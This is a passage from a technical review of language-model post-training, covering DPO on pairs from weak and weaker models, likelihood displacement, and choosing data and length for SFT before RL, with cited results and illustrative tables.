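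The roommates problem, whose right answer is 25, illustrates the possible effect. In the invented figures below, the student is right 80% of the time and β is 1. The preferred source is right only 40% of the time and usually answers 15 because it overlooks the word "twice". The rejected source is either A or B, each of which is right 20% of the time.

| Answer | Student before | Preferred source | Source A | Student after DPO against A | Source B | Student after DPO against B |
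|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (right) | 80% | 40% | 20% | 91% | 20% | 68% |
| 15 | 15% | 50% | 50% | 8% | 10% | 32% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 30% | 1% | 70% | 0.3% |

A student that perfectly imitated the preferred source would be right 40% of the time. DPO with source A supplying the rejected answers raises its accuracy to 91%, because the preferred source and A give the wrong answer 15 equally often, so DPO does not reinforce it. Source B is no more accurate than A, but it seldom answers 15. With B, 15 is five times as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones, so DPO trains the student to give it. A lower β magnifies both effects. At β = 0.5, accuracy would be 95% with source A and 46% with source B.

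Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple classifier, with two classes. Each model is a direction in d-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. A model 36° off is right 80% of the time, and one 90° off is right half the time. Two teachers label each point, and training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, right or wrong, the two changes cancel. On average, training moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's.

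Each direction consists of a part that points the right way and an error at right angles to it. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher make with the true direction, and let e₀, e_c and e_r be their errors. Subtracting one teacher from the other leaves a useful part, α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the better teacher really is better. It also leaves e_c − e_r, from which any error the teachers share has vanished. The student starts to improve if

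(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ ⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩

The angle brackets measure how much the teachers' remaining error points in the same direction as the student's. If the better teacher shares the student's mistakes and the weaker teacher doesn't, the right-hand side can exceed the left, and training then makes the student worse. The same happens with source B, which lacks a mistake that the student and the preferred source share. The left-hand side also shrinks as the student improves, so a strong student needs a larger delta or teachers with less remaining error.

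If the teachers' errors are random, they rarely align with the student's in a high-dimensional space. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs will help the student if there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models learn from much the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be random in this sense.

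The theorem also requires training to stop in time. A student trained too long would end up pointing along the difference between the teachers. In the 80% example, with unrelated errors, that student would be about 57% accurate, worse than either teacher, and even one stopped at the best point would reach only about 80.2%. If the teachers' errors were nearly the same (a cosine of 0.9 between them), the best result would be about 81.6%. The proof therefore explains how two weaker teachers can help at all, but not why Tülu gained six points.

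### When both answers become less likely

Only two of the 21 Qwen pairings left the student worse than before DPO. Both paired answers from the 72B model with answers from either the 32B or the 14B model. Geng and colleagues noticed that the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fell during this training. They suspect this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour.

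DPO training can make preferred answers less likely, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer falls from 40% to 30% and the rejected one from 30% to 5%, the loss improves, and 35 percentage points of probability move to other answers. This is harmless if those answers mean the same as the preferred one, but sometimes they mean the opposite.

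To isolate the effect, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

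A model scores each token by comparing the token's vector with a vector that represents the text so far. Suppose the tokens have two coordinates, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 3) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector along "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −2). (Real training also changes the tokens' own vectors.) Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results shows that the score changes by −4 for "No", −9 for "Never" and 0 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both, because the subtraction cancels the negative meaning that the two answers share. It cancels whatever the answers have in common, good or bad, which may be why pairs of excellent answers failed to help Tülu.

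Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They developed a score for how similar the two answers in a pair are in the model's internal representation. Removing the highest-scoring pairs largely prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

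### Deltas in the wrong direction

A larger model isn't better at everything. Geng and colleagues found that Qwen 3B scored 57.6 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), while Qwen 1.5B scored 71.1. After training on this pair, Tülu's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The reversed delta is probably only part of the cause, because Tülu's score also fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data and to 82.0 with the Llama pair, in which the larger model was more resistant.

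A model trained on pairs from just two models can also learn an accidental difference between those two. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that any habit that separates the two models throughout the dataset predicts which answer is preferred, even if the habit has nothing to do with quality.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training on preference pairs made of weak answers can be unstable and make the student worse, even when the preferred answers come from the better model. Differences in length may be one cause. In the Qwen 3B and 1.5B data, the rejected answers averaged 777 tokens and the preferred ones 709, perhaps because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. A student could lower its loss on such data partly by learning to write shorter answers.

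*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a failure in a different task, answering questions with a search tool. Pairs from a 7B and a 3B model of the ZeroSearch family lowered Qwen3-8B's score on one benchmark by 1.3 points. The paper doesn't establish why.

### The gap or the preferred answer

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred answer matters most and the gap between the two answers matters little, which seems to contradict the delta learning hypothesis. They started from the same model as the delta learning work, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They scored UltraFeedback answers with a reward model, built datasets with different combinations of quality and gap, and averaged three runs for each. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

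| Score of preferred answers | Gap to rejected answers | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 78.0 |

Widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers added at most 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the preferred answers stayed the same. Using better preferred answers with a similar gap added 7 to 9 points. Even the model trained on the poorest pairs outscored the model without DPO on all three tests, as Geng and colleagues would expect.

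The disagreement may come partly from the range of gaps. Geng and colleagues also found that a wider gap stops helping beyond a certain size, and all of these gaps may be past that point. The two studies score answers on different scales, so we can't tell from the published figures. The choice of tests also matters, because a gain of 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 alone would add only 0.8 to an average of eleven benchmarks, and the curve could easily look flat. In the Qwen pairings, a larger delta also often came with a better preferred answer, so the curve for the delta probably includes some effect of that answer's quality.

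The source of the rejected answers may explain more. Pan and colleagues argue from their formula that a model is unlikely to become much better than its preferred answers. This is true in the case they describe, where β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, because p_l then cancels p_ref and the trained model reproduces the source of the preferred answers. They also show that DPO with a small β comes close to SFT on the preferred answers when the rejected answers keep coming from the model as it trains. In their experiment, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and were within a point of each other on the other tests.

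When the rejected answers come from a weaker source, the same formula takes the student in the roommates example from 80% to 91%. Geng and colleagues' reversed control fits this account. They paired preferred answers from a weaker model with rejected answers from the student itself, and the student got worse, as it would under SFT on weak answers. Weak preferred answers are therefore safer when the rejected answers come from an even weaker source.

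Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the comparison to long reasoning traces, with Nemotron-8B as the student. SFT on a 7B model's maths solutions made the student worse, while DPO with those solutions preferred over a 3B model's helped about as much as DPO on verified pairs from DeepSeek-R1. They then kept the 3B model as the source of rejected answers and took the preferred answers from increasingly strong models. Maths scores hardly changed, but science and code scores rose. Better preferred answers also widened the quality gap between the two sides of each pair, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the gains.

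Another of Lee and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with the rest. They paired solutions by a single 4B model according to whether the final answer was right. Nemotron-8B's maths score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four combinations, including the one with wrong solutions labelled as preferred and right ones as rejected. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. They may be right, but some of the gain could also come from DPO on these solutions in any order. A run with randomly ordered pairs would help separate the two explanations.

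### Why weak supervision failed elsewhere

Ye and colleagues found that DPO added little or nothing when both the demonstrations and the comparisons came from a small model. Their experiment differs from the Tülu one in at least three ways.

| | Geng and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, trained on strong answers | a model trained on a smaller model's flawed answers |
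| Source of the pairs | two other models of different sizes | two samples from the model being trained |
| Labels | the larger model's answer wins | a small model chooses |

DPO did improve the poor starting model when an oracle made the comparisons, so the starting model can't be the whole explanation. The labels must matter, but their accuracy alone may not account for the difference. The size rule is also unreliable for single pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* tested it on reasoning problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and the rule picked the correct one only about two thirds of the time.

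The kind of error may matter more. A size label is wrong when the smaller model happens to do better, which may be unrelated to the student's weaknesses. Ye and colleagues built their judge and their demonstrator from the same small pretrained model, so the judge may prefer the same mistakes that the student learned from the demonstrator. The logistic-regression condition fails in that case, because the error in the preferences points in the same direction as the student's own. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

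Errors in the judge's labels could do more damage when both answers in a pair come from the same model. If the answers come from two models of different sizes, the models differ in ability across the whole dataset, so thousands of noisy labels still point towards the better one on average. Two samples from one model have no such built-in difference, so the training signal comes entirely from the judge's preferences.

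Very low learning rates and a single pass through the data may have protected Tülu by limiting how much it changed. A stronger KL penalty probably did not protect it. Geng and colleagues set β to 5 or 10, but their loss divides β by the length of the answer, so the effective value for a 700-token answer is about 0.007 to 0.014. That is around the bottom of the range that Ye and colleagues tried, where unreliable comparisons made the student worse.

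All of Geng and colleagues' students had already been through competent post-training, so their results don't show that weak pairs can repair a model damaged by poor SFT. One test would be to fine-tune a student on a small model's flawed answers, then run DPO on pairs from two other small models. If the preferred answers came from the model that wrote the SFT targets, DPO could reinforce the mistakes the student had copied, unless the rejected answers contained the same mistakes.

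## Choosing data and length for the first stage

Attempts to repair a damaged model may fail, so a developer who has only mediocre example answers should try to limit the damage beforehand. The options are to skip SFT, keep it short, improve the answers, or change the loss so that poor answers count for less. A developer can combine them, and the best choice depends largely on whether the model already knows the format and whether later training will use a reliable reward.

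### Skipping SFT

Skipping SFT avoids any harm from bad targets, but later training then starts from a model that may not answer in the right form. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) measured the effect of skipping SFT. For each fixed total of training examples, from 100 to 20,000, it compared five splits between SFT targets and preference pairs, ranging from all SFT to none. The base models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were trained with SFT followed by DPO. The four tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems.

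With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, it usually helped to make a larger share of them preference pairs. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

DPO did badly without any SFT. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions, but only modestly better at maths. The researchers call this the cold-start problem, and a little SFT largely solves it. Using 1,000 of 10,000 examples for SFT improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%.

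A manual check of 50 replies to GSM8K problems found that the base model often gave only a word or a phrase, even when the prompt told it to work in steps. DPO alone encouraged some working but didn't teach the required layout. DPO tends to penalise large departures from the reference policy, and a step-by-step solution is a large departure when the base model is the reference. A lower β helped slightly, which is consistent with this explanation.

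The maths targets came from GPT-4o, so the study doesn't show whether 1,000 flawed targets would also solve the cold-start problem. They might, since the model mainly lacked a way of answering, and form-only targets were enough to prepare a model for GRPO. Price also favours a small SFT stage. The researchers paid $0.0023 per GPT-4o answer and $0.0011 per preference judgement, so 1,000 targets and 9,000 pairs cost $12.20, compared with $23 for 10,000 targets. Human answers and comparisons are closer in price. The researchers used separate prompts for the two stages because reusing them had given worse results in early experiments.

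A model may need SFT for one task but not for another. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on four kinds of task. For maths and instruction following, they used RL without SFT. The maths model's score on AIME 2026, a maths competition, rose from 6.5% to 25.8%, and a separate model trained on instructions rose from 46.0% to 86.2% on IFEval. The other two tasks, searching for information and serving a shop's customers, require tool calls in a set format, which the base model hadn't learned. When the researchers tried RL on search without SFT, the share of validly formatted replies fell and more replies ran past the length limit, so they used SFT first for both tasks.

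*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models trained to do research with search tools, found that about half of the projects it listed skipped SFT for simplicity. The others used SFT and reported steadier early training and faster learning.

The strength of the base model also matters. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained four models that read both images and text, with and without SFT before RL. The table gives average scores on four visual maths benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong.

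| Base model | Score before training (%) | Gain from adding SFT before GRPO | Gain from adding SFT before DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

Yu and colleagues attribute this to groups with no correct answers, which weak models produce more often. The source of the targets may also explain the pattern. The targets came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 32-billion-parameter relative, so the strongest student trained partly on its own answers and had less to learn from them than the weaker students did.

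SFT can also leave a model worse off after RL. In a preliminary coding experiment in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on solutions by GPT-5.4. Its score on MBPP+ fell from 35.9% to 6.3%. RL then raised it to 50.0%, but RL without SFT reached 61.3%. Misra and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly complete recovery in school maths. The solutions came from a much stronger model, so low quality is an unlikely cause. A mismatch in style or too much SFT seems more plausible.

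In Huang, Cheng and colleagues' maths experiments, SFT before RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on maths benchmarks from 45.5 to 48.2 but lowered its average on three general reasoning tests from 57.3 to 44.8. A developer deciding whether to skip SFT should therefore also test abilities outside the target task.

### Keeping SFT short

If a model lacks the format, a brief SFT stage can teach it while giving the model little time to learn the errors in the examples. *ReasonSTL* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B this way to translate English requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal notation for how signals should behave over time. Training makes one pass through the data with SFT, then nine with RL. The SFT pass teaches a JSON layout and the syntax of tool calls so that more of the early RL samples are readable.

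How short the stage should be depends on the task, and experiments disagree about when more SFT starts to hurt. *SPEAR* (2026) moved training data from RL to SFT in steps of 10%, tested Qwen3-4B on MATH, and got the best result with 30% of the data in SFT. The paper attributes the decline beyond that to a loss of variety in the model's answers, but each increase in SFT data also left less for RL, which could also have caused the decline.

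*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes of SFT. The runs that started after 1 and 16 passes eventually collapsed. After one pass, the model still used tools badly, and RL amplified its mistakes. After 16 passes, it had a higher pass@1 than after 8, so a developer who chose the starting point by pass@1 would have chosen a run that collapsed. The probabilities computed during sampling and during training also differed about five times as much after 16 passes as after 8, which can destabilise RL.

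It's safer to decide when to stop by looking at what the model writes than by looking at its SFT loss. *HaPRL* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by examining parts of an image over several turns. Versions with a lower SFT loss often got stuck examining the same part repeatedly. The researchers therefore ran each version on 20 held-out prompts and recorded how often it answered, pointed to a valid part of the image, and ran too long, along with its average length. Each prompt counts for five percentage points, so this test can detect loops but not small differences in accuracy.

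A developer could apply the same idea to other tasks by stopping SFT once the share of readable answers levels off, and checking that pass@k hasn't fallen. RL can correct most of the remaining format errors, as it did in *FormaFin*, so SFT doesn't have to remove them all.

### Improving the targets

Filtering removes the worst targets and leaves the others unchanged. A simple program can catch some of the worst. *HaPRL* started with 7,267 examples of models working through a task. It first removed those with more than six turns, then those dominated by repeated sentences or by phrases about recovering from a mistake, which left 6,057. Without the second filter, these patterns persisted through SFT and reappeared as loops.

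Other filters use a model to score each example. *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Fan, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested three published filters on OpenHermes, a set of 240,000 general examples. One counts the topics and intentions in an example, another uses a scorer trained with ChatGPT's help, and the third compares an answer with what the model could generate itself. Mistral 7B averaged 61.9 on six benchmarks after SFT on the full set, and between 64.0 and 64.7 after SFT on the filtered data. None of the filters checks answers against a key, so a fluent but wrong answer can still pass. Filtering for correctness requires an answer key, a set of tests, or a second model whose mistakes differ from those of the first.

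Rejection sampling replaces the targets instead. The model answers each prompt several times, and the developer keeps only the answers that pass a check. This suits the model's own style and excludes answers it can't produce, but it depends heavily on the checker. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of kept answers that are right is then

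p / (p + (1 − p) f)

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can be useless for hard ones. If f is 5%, the kept answers are 95% right when the model solves 50% of its problems, 69% right when it solves 10%, and 29% right when it solves 2%.

SFT may not pass on everything the source model can do, even when a reliable checker filters the data. Wang and colleagues trained a specialist from the same base model for each of their four tasks and had it answer each of its training prompts eight times. They removed near-duplicates and kept only answers that were correct, used tools properly and followed the interaction rules. They then fine-tuned the base model on all four sets together.

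| Test | Base model (%) | Specialist (%) | Base model after SFT on checked answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 6.5 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Natural Questions, with search | 13.3 | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| IFEval | 46.0 | 86.2 | 61.6 |
| Customer service for a shop | 3.5 | 33.2 | 5.9 |

The model learned nearly all of the search specialist's skill but little of the customer service specialist's. Each dataset's share of the mix was proportional to its size, which may have favoured some tasks. An equal mix raised the customer service score to 10.1%, still far below the specialist's. Most of the targets came from models that RL had already improved, so a developer starting from an untrained model would have fewer correct answers to collect.

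Rewriting keeps the content of a target but puts it in the student's own words. The earlier experiments on style suggest that this reduces harm, because students lost less ability when trained on their own rewrites, and damaged students recovered after training on their old replies. Each rewrite needs to be checked against the original, because the rewriter may drop a condition or introduce a mistake. The original also needs a separate check for correctness, because the rewrite may otherwise repeat its errors, such as the wrong answer that John has 15 in the roommates problem.

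Fan and colleagues went further and replaced the OpenHermes answers with new ones written by other models. Mistral 7B averaged 63.2 when trained on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 62.3 on Zephyr's and 60.2 on Yi-6B-Chat's. The researchers describe these results as a decline, although the first two are above the 61.9 from the original answers. Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, so it presumably writes most like the model being trained, but Llama's answers worked better. At least on these benchmarks, an answer's quality can evidently matter more than its familiarity.

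When people can only compare answers and not verify them, iterative label refinement offers another way to replace poor targets.

### Giving poor targets less weight

Fan and colleagues' own method, PoFT, keeps every example but uses other trained assistants to decide how much each one counts. Let s be the student's average log-probability per token for a target, and let s̄ be the average of the same quantity over the assistants. The loss is

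loss = −log σ(s − s̄)

This resembles the DPO loss, but it compares models on one answer where DPO compares two answers. Differentiating it gives the ordinary SFT gradient, averaged over tokens and multiplied by a weight:

weight = A / (A + P), where A = exp(s̄) and P = exp(s)

A is the typical probability that the assistants give to each token of the target, and P is the typical probability that the student gives. The values in the table are invented.

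| Target | A | P | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, not yet learned | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Sound, learned | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Garbled, not yet learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Garbled, learned | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

At first, the garbled target has nearly as much weight as the sound one. Its weight falls as the student starts to memorise it, so the protection comes later. The experiments fit this account. Fan and colleagues added 50,000 noisy examples to OpenHermes, made by matching prompts with random answers and corrupting the text. Ordinary SFT got worse over repeated passes, especially with the added noise, while PoFT remained stable.

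PoFT is much less sensitive to a single mistake in an otherwise good answer. Suppose the assistants give a probability of 0.8 to each of the first 29 tokens of a 30-token answer and 0.02 to the last, which is a wrong sum. A falls only from 0.80 to 0.71, and with P at 0.6, the weight falls from 0.57 to 0.54. If the assistants make the same mistake, the weight doesn't fall at all.

On the original OpenHermes data, PoFT raised Mistral 7B's average from 61.9 to 63.5 and Llama 3 8B's from 63.1 to 65.2. On two other datasets, where the assistants' scores varied less, it gained at most half a point. Some of the advantage lasted through preference training: Mistral models averaged 65.9 after PoFT and DPO, compared with 65.2 after SFT and DPO. But the best filter alone reached 64.7, and adding PoFT to it gained only 0.2 points. PoFT also requires assistants that can judge the data. One used here,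 Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged 68.2 itself, and a developer training a leading model may not have a better one available.

Another approach is to use preference pairs from the start. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) does this on the grounds that SFT on positive examples alone narrows the range of a model's answers too much. The cold-start results suggest that this would work best on a model that already follows the format.

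Huang, Cheng and colleagues' method, Prefix-RFT, uses the reward to determine how much the model learns from each demonstration. In each RL group, the model writes all but one of the answers from scratch. For the remaining answer, it receives the opening of a demonstration and has to finish it. A program checks all the answers, and the demonstration's opening gets the same score as the model's continuation.

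As in ordinary GRPO, training makes an opening more likely if it succeeds when the other attempts fail. In the roommates problem, a flawed opening that already reaches 15 would probably lead to a wrong answer, so training would make it less likely if any other attempt was right.

Demonstration tokens can cause much larger updates than tokens the model generates, so Prefix-RFT trains on only the 20% of demonstration tokens the model is most uncertain about. The demonstration openings it uses are long early in training, and shorter ones become more common later. Simply adding the SFT loss to RL lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maths average from 45.5 to 40.1. Prefix-RFT raised it to 51.8, compared with 48.2 for SFT followed by RL.

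The researchers also varied the model that wrote the demonstrations, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student.

| Training | Average of six maths tests (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.9 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| RL | 30.0 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Prefix-RFT, 32B demonstrator | 40.6 | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| Prefix-RFT, 7B demonstrator | 40.7 | 18.1 | 15.9 |
| Prefix-RFT, 1.5B demonstrator | 39.8 | 15.9 | 12.6 |

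Using the smallest demonstrator lowered scores by less than a point on average, although by more on the hardest tests. However, all three demonstrators had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so even the smallest had been trained on long maths solutions. The experiment shows that the method can work with a weaker demonstrator, but not that it can work with demonstrations full of errors. The researchers leave unreliable rewards to future work. The method could fail badly with such rewards, because a checker that wrongly accepts 15 as an answer would reinforce the openings that lead to it.

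### Matching the option to the situation

A developer can check whether a model can follow the format by sampling a few dozen answers and counting the readable ones. Errors are probably systematic if several annotators give the same wrong answer, or if one kind of mistake recurs across prompts. To assess the reward used in preference training, someone has to check a sample of its scores carefully.

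In the table, "experiment" means researchers have tested the option in roughly that situation, often with only one or two models. "Inference" means the recommendation follows from the mechanism or from experiments under different conditions.

| Format | Errors in targets | Later reward | Option | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Random | Reliable | Short SFT on examples with one layout, then RL | Experiment: Misra and colleagues used a few wrong sums |
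| Unknown | Systematic | Reliable | The same | Inference: RL removed planted errors, but after longer SFT |
| Unknown | Random | Unreliable | SFT with filtering or PoFT | Experiment: Fan and colleagues used scrambled answers |
| Unknown | Systematic | Unreliable | Iterative label refinement instead of DPO | Experiment: Ye and colleagues used small models as supervisors |
| Known | Random | Reliable | Skip SFT, or try Prefix-RFT if the model never solves the hard problems | Inference: the main tests used mostly sound demonstrations |
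| Known | Systematic | Reliable | The same | Inference: a reliable reward should reject the repeated mistake |
| Known | Random | Unreliable | Skip SFT and run DPO on pairs from a weak and a weaker model | Inference: Geng and colleagues' pairs helped, but their errors weren't purely random |
| Known | Systematic | Unreliable | Leave the model alone until a better check exists | Inference: both stages could teach the same mistake |
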